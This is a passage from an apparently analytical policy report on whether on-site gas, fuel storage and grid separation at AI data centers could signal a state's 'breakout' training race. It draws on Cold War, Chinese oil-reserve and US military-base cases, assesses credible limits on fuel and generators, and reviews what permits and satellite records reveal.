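Later evidence mostly supported the CIA. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1995 Pentagon-funded study for which the contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons officials. According to the interviews, no one in the Soviet leadership believed the official ideology that the country could survive a nuclear war. A 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study had found that Moscow could not win even if it struck first. BDM concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness.

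The same study also found that Soviet arms manufacturers had the political power to deliver more missiles than the armed forces had asked for, partly to avoid unemployment. American analysts largely missed this explanation and took the extra missiles as evidence of aggressive plans.

The interviews are limited evidence because the officials were speaking years after the events and had reason to present themselves as moderate. The Pentagon official who sponsored the study was also not fully satisfied with its findings. The study faulted American analysts for giving too little weight to the possibility that Moscow would strike first if it thought an attack was coming. *Armageddon Insurance*, a history based on American, Russian and Ukrainian archives (Geist, 2019), offers separate evidence about the American and Soviet civil defense programs, which its publisher describes as mostly failures.

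The most informative evidence was that the Soviet Union had not spread out its factories or rehearsed evacuating its cities, as a government that expected to fight a nuclear war and recover from it would have done. Its shelters were weaker evidence, because almost any government that feared a nuclear attack would build some. By the 1980s Switzerland, which had no nuclear weapons, had shelter places for most of its people.

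Team B's preference for doctrine over physical evidence therefore misled it, because Soviet leaders were less confident than their doctrine suggested. Team B's point about combined effects was reasonable for estimating what Soviet forces could do, but it was weaker as evidence of intent, because shelters, hardened command posts and stronger silos could all follow from the same fear of an American attack.

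American analysts had seen protection as a sign of aggression, and Soviet officials made a similar mistake. They saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos had relatively little protection and stood close together. They concluded that the missiles were for a first strike, since such silos would be unlikely to survive an attack.

Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how Team B's alarming conclusions influenced later US intelligence estimates. Four years after the panel reported, an article in The New York Review of Books argued that its conclusions were wrong or distorted but had enormous consequences for American defense spending.

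### China's oil reserves

China imports about 70% of its oil, much of it through the Strait of Malacca, which a hostile navy could try to close. It began building a strategic reserve in 2004 and has since filled tanks and underground caverns along its coast. In late 2023 Beijing quietly began ordering state companies to buy more oil, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A recent energy law also requires companies to hold reserves that the government can use in an emergency, according to The Business Times' *China's energy security push pays off as war roils Asia refiners*.

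The US Energy Information Administration estimates that China added 1.1 million barrels a day to its oil stockpile in 2025, or about 400 million over the year, and held nearly 1.4 billion by December (EIA). China does not publish these figures, so the agency works from trade, refining and third-party data. Estimates also depend on which stocks are counted as strategic. The Business Times reports that the satellite analysis firm Kayrros could see 413 million barrels in strategic storage and 851 million in commercial tanks.

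China has taken other steps that would help it withstand sanctions. It has built its own system for international payments in yuan, its central bank has bought gold, and its private refiners buy sanctioned oil at a discount.

Energy analysts usually attribute China's energy stockpile to low prices and concern about supply disruptions. *Gulf crisis tests China's energy stockpile*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, attributes the record imports of 2025 to geopolitical tension, low prices and a global glut. June Goh of Sparta Commodities told the Taipei Times that China has always wanted enough stocks because it depends so heavily on imports, and that possible disruptions in Russia and Iran had made this more urgent. *China seizes oil security opportunity* (ul-Haq, 2025) accepts both motives but adds a third, emergency planning for possible military action in the Taiwan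 Strait.

The reserve's size is unremarkable by international standards. RAND put it at 110–140 days of net imports in May 2026. The International Energy Agency requires its members to hold at least 90 days, and Japan has held more than 200 without anyone interpreting this as preparation for war.

Collins's 2024 testimony remains the most detailed analysis of such stocks as a warning. He modeled a blockade that began when China had 1.44 billion barrels in storage, close to the latest American estimate. The oil would last about five months without rationing, 13 months if China cut refining by 35%, and two years if it cut refining by 45%. With the 45% cut and an emergency pipeline from Russia, the oil would last almost four years. How long China could hold out therefore depends more on rationing than on the size of the stockpile.

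He also proposed seven warning signs. One is the use of more than 65% of China's above-ground crude storage capacity, which he would treat as a "yellow flag." China had about 1.8 billion barrels of capacity when he testified, and Kayrros's two figures add up to about 1.26 billion barrels, or 70% of that capacity. China may therefore have already passed his threshold, at a time when low prices and a new law also explain the purchases. If capacity has grown by 10% since then, the rate is 64%, which is below the threshold.

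Two of his other signs are more specific to Taiwan. One is diesel and jet fuel stored at depots within about 500 miles of the island, which an invasion would need, whereas crude stored near northern refineries would serve the whole economy. The other is that China might try to jam the satellite radar that measures its oil storage tanks. Neither has a good commercial explanation, and the commentary on Chinese stockpiles in 2025 and 2026 is mostly about crude. The most informative details would be the type of fuel and where it is stored.

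Collins also lists underground storage, but he gives commercial reasons for it. Caverns cost less to run, last longer and free up expensive coastal land. Burying oil is therefore weaker evidence of intent than burying a gas plant would be.

The Iran war, which began in late February 2026, was the reserve's first serious test. Chinese crude imports fell 23% from March to July compared with a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *How Xi Jinping turned oil from a weakness into a geopolitical weapon*. In the second quarter, imports fell by 3.5 million barrels a day from a year earlier, but refining fell by only 1.6 million. China can cover part of the 1.9 million difference by no longer adding to its stocks. If it had been adding 1.1 million barrels a day in the second quarter of 2025, it drew down only about 0.8 million a day in the same quarter of 2026, or 5% of the reserve over three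 months.

That experience supports the ordinary explanation, since China used the reserve to cushion a disruption it did not cause. It also showed that China could endure a blockade better than many analysts had thought. In the New York Times article *China Stockpiled Oil, and Now It Could Dominate the Energy Landscape*, Elliott and Bradsher (2026) report that former US officials think the threat of an oil cutoff may no longer deter Beijing from invading or blockading Taiwan. Libby similarly argues in *Will China's Increased Oil Supplies Change Xi's Taiwan Calculus* that China's energy weakness may no longer drive Xi Jinping's decisions.

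These arguments hold even if China did not build the reserve for a war. A stockpile bought for ordinary reasons could still remove a restraint, as Germany's foreign minister expected forts on the western border to do. Nobody can yet say which explanation is right, because China has not attacked Taiwan or published its reasons. Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Patel (RAND, 2026, *China's strategic petroleum reserve as a geoeconomic tool*) judge that the reserve is mainly for supply disruptions but could also give Beijing considerable leverage over energy markets.

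### Backup power at US military bases

American bases buy most of their electricity from the public grid. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, warned that a long blackout could stop critical missions. In 2017 the Army told its bases to prepare to supply those missions with power and water for 90 days without outside help, and in 2020 it reduced the requirement to 14 days. Congress has since required that power for critical missions at US bases be available 99.9% of the time by the end of fiscal year 2030.

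The armed forces test their preparations by disconnecting bases from the grid. Fort Bragg in North Carolina did this without warning in April 2019 and apologized to residents afterward.

Small reactors are the newest part of the effort. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028. The Army announced its microreactor program, Janus, in October 2025 and named nine candidate sites in November. Private companies would own and operate the reactors, each producing less than 20 MW.

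Neither Russia nor China appears to have publicly treated these measures as preparation for war. The best-known objections came from American critics of an earlier mobile reactor project, who warned that a reactor near a battlefield would become a target. Public silence is weak evidence of what Russian and Chinese analysts think in private, but they have good reasons to be calm. They already assume that American bases are meant to operate in wartime. Two weeks of backup power for a few buildings gives a base no new weapon, and they can read in the published rule roughly how long the backup should last.

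The rule's 14 days apply only to critical missions, not to the whole base or the surrounding economy. A gigawatt AI campus that applied the same standard to its full load would need about 140,000 cubic meters of liquefied gas, which a foreign analyst would probably find much harder to ignore.

A government can be open about a power plant while keeping a related military plan secret. In 1960 the U.S. Army installed a small reactor at Camp Century, under the Greenland ice, and presented the camp as a research station. It was also studying Project Iceworm, a secret plan to hide hundreds of nuclear missiles in tunnels under the ice. The Army gave up the plan because the ice moved too much, and the Danish public learned of it only in the 1990s. The reactor was the right size for a small camp, so an accurate estimate of its output would not have revealed the missile plan.

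The May 2025 order also told the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centers at or working with its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate. A foreign government could reasonably see generators at such a data center as military equipment, even if a private company had bought them to open it sooner.

### Comparing the four

| | Germany, 1936 | Soviet Union, 1970s | China, 2020s | US bases |
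|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fuel program due to finish in 18 months | Faster after the late 1960s, but no crash effort | About 400 million barrels added in 2025 | First Army microreactor due by late 2028 |
| Cost beyond commercial sense | Very high | Small share of the defense budget | Low, since oil was cheap | High for the first reactors |
| Secrecy | Plan public, war deadline secret | Civil defense manuals public, costs secret | Size of the reserve secret | Goals and candidate sites public |
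| Military steps at the time | Conscription, troops in the Rhineland | Large missile buildup | Growing navy, exercises around Taiwan | Existing global forces |
| How rivals judged it | As preparation for war, correctly | Divided, and the more alarming view was mostly wrong | Divided, with no answer yet | No public alarm |

High cost separates Germany from the Soviet Union and China better than the other features do. It is still an imperfect test, because the American microreactors would also fail it and a government may pay extra out of fear. On-site gas power for AI passes easily because a plant quickly pays for itself.

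Speed is weaker evidence of intent when there is a commercial reason to hurry. China bought oil quickly in 2025 partly because it was cheap, and the rush to build gas plants for AI also has a commercial motive. Secrecy did not distinguish the cases either. China hides the size of its reserve, while Hitler announced his plan publicly and kept only its purpose private.

Accompanying military steps helped observers interpret the German preparations but misled them about the Soviet ones. The Soviet missile buildup was real, and it made the shelters look like part of a plan to win a nuclear war. An analyst who already fears a government tends to see everything it builds as threatening, and so may count the military steps twice, once in the starting estimate and again as new evidence.

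These comparisons rest on four well-known cases. Germany and China drew attention because war followed or seems possible. A fair sample would also include the many countries that have stored oil or built shelters without alarming anyone. Only the German and Soviet cases have a reasonably clear answer, and each answer depends on documents or interviews that became available decades later. The lessons also reflect the choices of particular leaders, so a fifth case could easily reverse the ranking of the clues.

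None of the four cases concerns AI. Oil reserves and shelters protect a whole country for months or years, while a generator protects one campus and perhaps one training run. Except in the case of I. G. Farben, governments made most of the decisions, so the cases offer little evidence of how a rival would judge a private company that buys its own turbines. None of the observers believed that a few weeks of uninterrupted work at one site could settle the contest, as a government that feared an AI breakout might.

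## Limits on size, fuel storage and grid separation that could reassure

An owner who worries that a rival state will misread its on-site power could promise to install fewer generators, store less fuel, or remove the turbines by a certain date. The rival should believe such a promise only if an owner preparing for a breakout would be reluctant to make it.

### When a limit is believable

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending heavily up front, for example to mobilize troops. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has applied both methods to AI, along with two later additions: costs that fall due in the future, and up-front costs that the sender can recover over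 time.

Reassurance is usually harder than making a threat believable, according to Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. He argues that a signal is credible if it would be costly to a dishonest sender, whether or not it costs an honest one anything. For a power plant, this means that a limit has to hurt a breakout project more than a commercial one. Let B be what a project gains by looking harmless and C be what the limit costs it. The limit separates the two kinds of project if

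C < B for the commercial project, and C > B for the breakout project.

Money alone rarely meets the second condition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it also keeps its chance to dominate, so it will pay any sunk cost that a peaceful state would pay. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a state loses only if it breaks its word. For example, a developer might post $1 billion and forfeit it if its turbines stayed past an agreed date. Losing that money would matter to a company, but a government that expected to dominate the world would readily give it up.

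Suppose that 80% of commercial campuses and 20% of breakout campuses would accept a certain limit. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, so an analyst who put the chance of a breakout project at 2% should lower it to 0.5% if the campus accepts. If 80% of breakout campuses would also accept, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 2%.

A limit can be useful even if a breakout project adopts it, as long as the project can't escape it later. A campus that actually has only five days of fuel will stop soon after its outside supplies do, whatever its owner intends. Patell and Guest call the extreme version a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared behavior very difficult or impossible. But if the owner can drop the limit when a crisis begins, a breakout project gives up almost nothing by adopting it.

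### Limits that a breakout project would accept

A ceiling on the capacity ratio would do little to reassure a rival. Spare units explain a ratio of up to about 1.5 once the analyst counts cooling, as at Shackelford County, so most commercial campuses could meet a ceiling of 1.5. A breakout campus could meet it too, because it needs a ratio of only 1.0 to run everything and about 0.25 to run 100,000 chips. A ceiling low enough to constrain a breakout campus would also rule out every off-grid commercial campus, and even a ceiling of 1.5 would exclude some ordinary plants that use a few very large turbines.

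Limits in air permits look tougher because regulators enforce them. As Holbrook and colleagues explain, an operator that accepts an emissions cap and later wants to raise it faces the full federal review, as if the plant were new. But the cap applies to a year's total emissions. Without a cap, the eastern plant first planned for Project Jupiter could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Its cap of 245 tons would still have let it run at full output for about 170 days, nearly twice as long as a typical large training run.

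A connection to the public grid is weak reassurance, because a planner who expected sabotage would want one too. How much the campus depends on the grid matters more. Even a 1 GW campus that generates only 250 MW itself could run 100,000 chips through a blackout.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is closer to real dependence on the grid. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Microsoft chose it for its reliable utility power and left out on-site generation and backup batteries for the AI chips. This saves Microsoft money, but a breakout project that copied the design would lose power in any blackout that reached the site. The design easily passes Yoder's test, but it works only where a utility has enough power to sell.

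Grid operators are also writing more contracts that let them cut a customer's load. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) summarizes proposals that six of them filed after federal regulators questioned their rules. PJM would require customers on its new transmission services to show they can reduce their use within five minutes. One failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and another would end it. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, would offer a service that cuts customers' load to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour.

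A campus that took the Southwest Power Pool's offer without generators would give a rival some evidence that it depended on the grid, because wholesale prices often pass $25 and the interruptions would slow training badly. Few AI developers would accept those interruptions. Most would buy generators, as the 30-minute condition in Texas allows, and the contract would then make the campus more independent of the grid.

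Another weakness of these contracts as reassurance to a foreign government is that the grid operator answers to the same authorities as the campus. In a crisis, a government that wanted the training run to finish could tell the operator to keep supplying the campus and cut off other customers instead. The contract might restrain a company acting without its government's support, but it wouldn't restrain the government.

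Selling surplus power to the public fails to reassure rivals for a similar reason. It gives an innocent explanation for a large plant and earns money in peacetime, so the owner of a breakout project would want to do it too. The owner could also stop exporting within minutes. Exports may even protect the campus, because an attack on the plant would cut power to nearby homes.

### Limits that would hurt a breakout project

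A limit on stored fuel comes closer to passing the test. Suppose a campus could store no more than five days of fuel at full load, about the length of the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown. Few commercial owners would want more. Under the guesses in the earlier worked example, the limit would inconvenience 30% of breakout projects but only 1% of commercial ones.

The ceiling should limit stored energy rather than days of fuel, because a 1 GW campus with five days of fuel could run a 250 MW training job for 20 days. For that campus, the limit would be 120,000 MWh of electricity. The ceiling would have to count diesel as well as liquefied natural gas (LNG) wherever the generators can burn both. It should also limit tank size, because filling an empty tank is faster than building one. A private pipe to an underground gas store would defeat the rule unless the store counted too.

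The same limit on stored fuel would not suit every country. A Texas gas campus could easily meet a five-day ceiling, but a Chinese coal plant normally keeps weeks of coal in its yard. China might see an equal ceiling as a burden on it alone. An agreement would probably need a separate allowance for coal, which would let Chinese campuses run much longer on stored fuel.

A fixed end date for bridge power could also reassure rivals, if the machines are removed rather than kept as backup. A commercial owner would lose some reliability but could sell the machines in a market where new turbines are scarce. Holbrook and colleagues describe the resale of one delivery slot at 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above with all costs included. No resale price would compensate a breakout project for losing its ability to run through a blackout.

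The weak part of a promise to remove on-site turbines by 2028 is the date. Mississippi has approved a permanent successor to xAI's temporary turbines, and the Southwest Power Pool's bridge service can last up to seven years. Utilities also miss their own deadlines, so a developer acting in good faith could easily break the promise. It would be safer to promise removal within, say, six months of the day the grid connection can carry the full load.

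Many owners would still refuse such limits. Microgrid Knowledge's *Data Center Executives Say Islanding Important* reports a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini in which 86% of data center executives called the ability to separate from the grid during outages an important competitive advantage. If so many commercial owners want that ability, keeping the turbines is weak evidence of a breakout.

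### One site, two designs

The two designs below serve the same campus, which has a total load of 1 GW including cooling. The ordinary one has engines with normal redundancy, a small grid connection and two days of LNG. The alarming one has twice the generation it needs, a full-size grid connection and a month of LNG. Endurance is calculated assuming that fuel runs out before water or anything else.

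| | Ordinary design | Alarming design |
|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | 1,300 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Capacity ratio | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Import limit | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| LNG storage | 20,000 cubic meters | 300,000 cubic meters |
| Endurance at 1,000 MW | 2 days | 30 days |
| Endurance at 250 MW | 8 days | 120 days |
| If only the pipeline stops | full load for about 2.7 days, then 250 MW from the grid | full load from the grid |
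| Cost of the power plant | about $3.5 billion | about $5.4 billion |
| Cost of LNG tanks and fuel | under $0.1 billion | $0.4–0.7 billion |

The plant costs are based on Holbrook and colleagues' figure of $5 billion for a plant supporting an off-grid gigawatt of computing. If such a plant has the same proportions as the one at Shackelford County, it has about 1,840 MW of generators, so each kilowatt of generating capacity costs about $2,700. The storage figure is much less certain. It is based on $1,000–2,000 per cubic meter for tanks and the equipment that turns the liquid back into gas, and on LNG at $16 per million Btu. That is four times a pipeline price of $4, the markup Oracle reportedly paid in Utah. The estimates exclude the grid connection because its price depends on the local network.

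The alarming design spends most of its extra money on generators but gets most of its extra endurance from fuel tanks. Adding the same tanks to the ordinary site would cost roughly half a billion dollars and raise its endurance from 2 days to 30, while its capacity ratio would stay at an unremarkable 1.3. Without its tanks, the alarming site would still have a ratio of 2.0, but it would stop within hours if it lost both the grid and the pipeline. An agreement that capped generators and ignored fuel would therefore allow the ordinary site with tanks, even though it could run far longer without outside supply than the alarming site without them.

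None of these costs would stop a determined government. Holbrook and colleagues report that a campus with its own power commonly costs more than $20 million per megawatt to develop, or $20 billion for a gigawatt, so the month of fuel adds only 2–4%. A company has less reason to buy the fuel. By Thomas's estimate of about $30 million in lost revenue per idle day, the fuel would have to prevent two or three weeks of downtime to pay for itself.

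### How quickly an owner could undo each limit

A rival needs time to notice that an owner has abandoned a limit and to decide how to respond. The next table assumes that noticing takes two weeks.

| Limit | Fastest way around it | Time needed | Warning left for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying connected to the grid | open a breaker | seconds | none |
| Accepting cuts, or exporting power | a government order | hours | none |
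| Keeping a large tank empty | 250 trucks a day | 18 days | about 4 days |
| Removing the turbines | bring in mobile units | about 3 months | about 11 weeks |
| Capping generators | order more engines | 15–24 months | over a year |
| Having no large LNG tank | build one | 2–3 years | about 2 years or more |

The truck estimate is for a 180,000-cubic-meter tank, and the construction time is typical of large import terminals. The three-month figure for turbines is roughly how long xAI took to start its first Memphis cluster after generators began to arrive. Another operator might be slower, but Elon Musk has since bought a company that makes or supplies mobile gas turbines, according to Axios. Satellites also couldn't detect an order for engines, so it would go unnoticed at first.

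Trucking in liquefied gas would be a hard way to get around a limit on fuel storage. A campus without large tanks would need 250 deliveries a day throughout a crisis, from liquefaction plants that an attacker could also cut off. Its owner could install smaller factory-built tanks, but these hold only around 1,000 cubic meters each, so a month at full load would take about 300 of them. A 250 MW training run would still need 75.

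The 1972 treaty on missile defenses, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a precedent, limited large radars as well as interceptor missiles, partly because radars took years to build and interceptors could be produced much faster. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union never finished it and eventually admitted the violation. Fuel tanks are the nearest equivalent to those radars because they are slow to build and hard to hide.

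Some limits that are slow to reverse would be unacceptable to a developer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests dismantling data centers, chips or chip factories as possible ways for countries to verifiably roll back their AI infrastructure and lengthen breakout times. Those steps would take far longer to reverse than the removal of some generators, but they would also destroy the business that the generators serve.

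A change of leadership could undo a promise, just as a delivery of turbines could. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A state's intentions may be peaceful when it makes a commitment but change once new officials take office or the chance to dominate becomes real. A company's promise is weaker still, because its government might take over the campus. Foreign analysts may not distinguish the company from its government anyway. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, to American state power.

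### Storms, hackers and grid regulators

Natural disasters give data center owners good reason to want backup power, regardless of any rival state. The American Security Project reports that 79% of the 97 data center markets tracked by one climate analytics firm face acute risk from floods, wind, wildfire or other hazards. Five days of fuel would cover most of these emergencies but might not be enough after a hurricane that closed roads and pipelines for weeks.

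Foreign hacking is a harder objection to a fuel ceiling. American investigators found that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had compromised about 200 infrastructure organizations, including 13 gas pipeline operators. US officials believe that China wants to be able to disrupt American infrastructure in a conflict over Taiwan. An American company would therefore have a specific reason to store fuel, and a Chinese request for a ceiling would ask it to remain vulnerable to China's own hackers. Washington is unlikely to accept a ceiling without some restraint on that hacking.

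Yoder finds a general obstacle to reassurance in that many of the available signals leave an honest sender more exposed to third parties. Honest senders therefore avoid those signals, which makes dishonest senders harder to detect. For example, a Gulf campus that emptied its fuel tanks to reassure China would also be easier for Iran to shut down.

Security advocates want to go in the opposite direction. The American Security Project argues that "continuity of compute" requires more data centers and electricity. It describes a fully fault-tolerant data center as one that duplicates its whole system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. A 1 GW campus running on its own power would then need at least 2,000 MW of generators, the same as the alarming design.

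Its main concern, however, is the AI that government agencies and infrastructure operators use every day. An operator can protect this work, called inference, by keeping copies of a finished model at several sites. A training run doesn't need the same protection, since a blackout delays it without interrupting anyone's service. Limits could therefore apply only to the few campuses that train the most advanced models. Many campuses do both training and inference, though, and an outsider would struggle to tell which chips were doing which.

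Grid regulators are taking different approaches to large customers. Policymakers are signaling that approval may depend on whether these customers can supply their own power, according to Data Center Frontier's *Policy Shock*. New England's grid operator has proposed that large customers who want firm service bring new power supply, Holland & Knight reports. PJM would let a retail customer offset no more than 50 MW of its grid use with generation behind its meter, with some exemptions. That would make a large private plant less attractive to a campus that keeps its grid connection.

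PJM also wanted to curtail new large customers that had no matching new generation. Federal regulators rejected that plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency, but that state regulators should write the rules (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

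The conflict between self-supply and reassurance may be smaller than it looks. Regulators mostly want data centers to add generation and pay for their share of the grid. A new plant elsewhere on the same network could meet both demands without letting any campus run independently of the grid. It would not help a developer that can't get a grid connection.

A fuel ceiling with a likelihood ratio of one quarter would reassure an ordinary observer only modestly. It would lower the observer's estimate from 2% to 0.5%, and neither figure would justify an attack. The ceiling matters more to an analyst who starts at 5% and reaches 9.5% after seeing the generators, because it would lower that estimate to about 2.6%, below the 5% threshold for action in the earlier example.

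A voluntary ceiling would also cast suspicion on owners who refused it. In that example, 20% of the 297 self-powered commercial campuses would refuse, or about 59, along with about five of the six breakout campuses. A campus that refused would have a 7.5% chance of belonging to a breakout project, which is also above the 5% threshold. Nearly all the owners under suspicion would be innocent, and some would have refused only because their campuses are on a hurricane-prone coast.

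A compulsory ceiling would avoid that problem. Every owner would have to comply, so rivals could not infer intent from compliance, but a breakout campus would still have only five days of fuel. The rule might not need to cover many sites. Axios reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity in total. Only some of those projects will train frontier models.

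## What power disclosure already reveals and what it could add

A limit on fuel or generators reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. In the United States, outsiders can already learn a great deal about a private power plant, because its owner needs permission from several government offices and most of the paperwork is public. But the files have the least information on the numbers a worried government would most want, such as how much power the campus draws, how much the grid could supply and how much fuel is in the tanks.

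### How outsiders work out a site's power

Air permits are usually the best starting point. Thomas found that they often list turbine models and capacities that a company's press release leaves out. Thomas (2026) explains in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* that Cleanview's staff check Texas's permit database every day. In November 2026, they found out within days that the state had ended its pause on data center permits.

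Gas pipeline filings show whether a plant will have fuel. A company building an interstate pipeline must apply to federal regulators and state the route, pipe diameter and daily volume. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 13.2-mile line in Louisiana that could carry a billion cubic feet a day to the utility plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus. That is enough gas for about 5 GW of engines. A pipeline within Texas needs less paperwork, but one developer there disclosed a 31-mile, $120 million extension in a local tax financing plan.

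Reactors leave the most public records. The NRC publishes license applications, with security details removed, and posts the power level of every commercial reactor each day, so a foreign analyst can see whether Comanche Peak is running at full power. A company that builds under the Energy Department's authority instead, as Oklo now plans to, will probably leave fewer public records.

Companies also tell investors things they don't tell the public. In July 2026 Liberty Energy said that a planned 2 GW campus in West Texas would start on its own power and might take a grid connection in 2028, which came close to announcing when the campus would stop running independently of the grid.

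Satellite photographs show how much a developer has built. In May 2026, Thomas could count 18 of the 32 engines planned for an EdgeConneX campus in Ohio. He found no battery permits for Meta's nearby New Albany plants, but he could see storage containers beside the generators. Photographs of Meta's Bowling Green site, whose gas plant is supposed to run without the grid, show a large utility substation a few hundred feet away. Meta had also promised local officials to pay for substations and transmission lines, so Thomas expects the campus to join the grid eventually.

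Thermal images show which machines are running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial thermal images of xAI's first Memphis site. At least 33 of the 35 turbines were hot, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were in use. An analyst with the same equipment could follow a plant's output over time, if clouds and flight rules allowed.

### How Cleanview linked Amazon to a Texas gas plant

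In January 2026, Texas's environmental regulator gave the developer Pacifico Energy an air permit for 7.65 GW of gas generation at GW Ranch, the Amazon site in Pecos County mentioned in the first section. Baddour reports in *Country's Largest Air Pollution Permit Issued to Power Plant for Data Centers* that the plant may emit more than 12,000 tons of regulated pollutants a year and up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases. Anyone could look up where the plant would be and that it would have 35 turbines, but the customer was still unknown.

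Amazon's name appeared seven months later, when it filed three construction permits for data center buildings. *Scoop* reports that Cleanview's staff then saw in satellite images that crews had begun clearing land at the site described in the plant's air permit. They asked Amazon, which confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned to buy the plant's power. The news agency AFP reported the confirmation on August 8 (ARY News, *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers*, 2026).

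None of these clues would have been enough alone. The air permit didn't list a customer, and the building permits didn't describe a power plant. The land could have been cleared for almost any project. Connecting them depended on matching their locations, and a company that wanted to hide its involvement could have filed its building permits through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

The plant's size is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Gulf News gave it as 7.5 GW, and the permit's 7.65 GW is the combined maximum rating of all 35 turbines. Cleanview later clarified that the same permit describes a nominal delivered output of 5 GW. The maximum is 1.53 times the nominal output, which is about the margin other off-grid plants need for spare units and hot weather. An analyst who assumed that the campus would use 7.65 GW would overstate its power use by about half.

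The emissions ceiling doesn't show how much power the site will generate, because a permit sets a legal maximum and companies rarely emit that much. Burning gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so at 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, 33 million tons would cover about 7.2 GW running all year.

Amazon's spokesperson volunteered that the site would "transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow," information that no permit contains. Amazon thus explains the plant as bridge power, but gives no year for the transition, peak load or figure for stored fuel.

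### Where the records mislead

Power figures for one site can differ widely without anyone being dishonest. The air permit application for the Nexus campus near Hubbard, Texas, covers about seven times the capacity its contracted gas could run, as the section on gas plants noted. Mint's *Google nears massive financing agreement for Anthropic's 500-megawatt data center project*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, puts the campus at about 500 MW at first and possibly 7.7 GW eventually.

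| Figure for the Hubbard campus | Capacity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports of the first phase | about 500 MW | what the developer expects to deliver first |
| Gas contract | about 750 MW | what the contracted gas can run |
| Pending air permit | 5,230 MW | the largest fleet the developer might install |
| Press reports of later plans | about 7,700 MW | an ambition |

An analyst who divided the permit figure by the first-phase figure would get a capacity ratio above 10, which would look like an extraordinary effort to keep the site running. If the analyst used the gas contract figure instead, the ratio would be 1.5, which is ordinary. Both calculations use real figures, but the first compares a possible final plant with an initial load.

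For months it was also unclear who would use the campus. In mid-2026 Thomas called a deal with Anthropic a rumor. By August, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) named Anthropic as the main tenant and reported that Google was backing part of the $16 billion financing. So lenders' announcements identified an AI developer before the power records did.

Building records help a little with timing. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026), which reviews new buildings for disabled access, lists a 491,378-square-foot data center at the site, due for completion in October 2027. Another of its entries lists a second building of the same size, due in January 2028. Mint's article had suggested the campus could be ready in 2026. Neither state entry gives an electrical load, and floor area is a poor substitute because some halls hold far denser equipment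 than others.

A permit can also understate a plant's size. VoltaGrid's first permit for the Shackelford County campus covered 709 MW, less than half of what the site needs. The state replaced it in November 2026 with one for 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Until then, an analyst who trusted the permit over the press releases would have underestimated the power planned for one of OpenAI's most important sites.

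Some permits cost so little that they are weak evidence that a project will go ahead. Holbrook and colleagues found that a Texas application for a 560 MW fuel cell plant carried a $900 fee and was approved in less than four weeks. The approval confirmed that the equipment fitted a standard emissions category, but not that the developer had a customer, financing or a gas supply.

### Where the records are missing

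Ohio has a fast approval route for behind-the-meter power plants. Under a 2025 law, the state decides within 45 days, without public notice or a hearing, and the developer need not consult local officials. Thomas still tracks Ohio's plants, partly because they are visible in satellite images and partly because other rules apply. For example, a fuel cell installation at an Amazon data center in Hilliard also needed an air permit from the state's environmental agency. The fast route mainly removes the early warning that a hearing would give.

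Texas has similar gaps. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reports that regulators are letting data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review. University of Houston's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* explains that the smallest plants can qualify under general rules, and somewhat larger ones can register for a standard permit within weeks. Neighbors get no notice and cannot demand a hearing. The registrations still enter the state's files, so a foreign analyst who searches for them will know more about the plants than nearby residents who don't.

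A power plant that never connects to the grid does not appear in ERCOT's queue and may also be missing from the main federal survey. In that survey, the Energy Information Administration collects the capacity, fuel and planned retirement date of US generators at plants of 1 MW or more, but only if the plant or its site has a grid connection. Permanently off-grid campuses are therefore among the least visible in official statistics, although their power supply most needs explaining.

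Public disclosures often omit a data center's load even when they describe its power plant in detail. In June 2026, Google announced a Texas campus with more than 1 GW of wind, solar and batteries, but POWER's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* notes that Google did not disclose the data center's peak demand or opening date. Without the load, nobody can calculate a capacity ratio or how many days a site's stored fuel would last.

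### China and the Gulf

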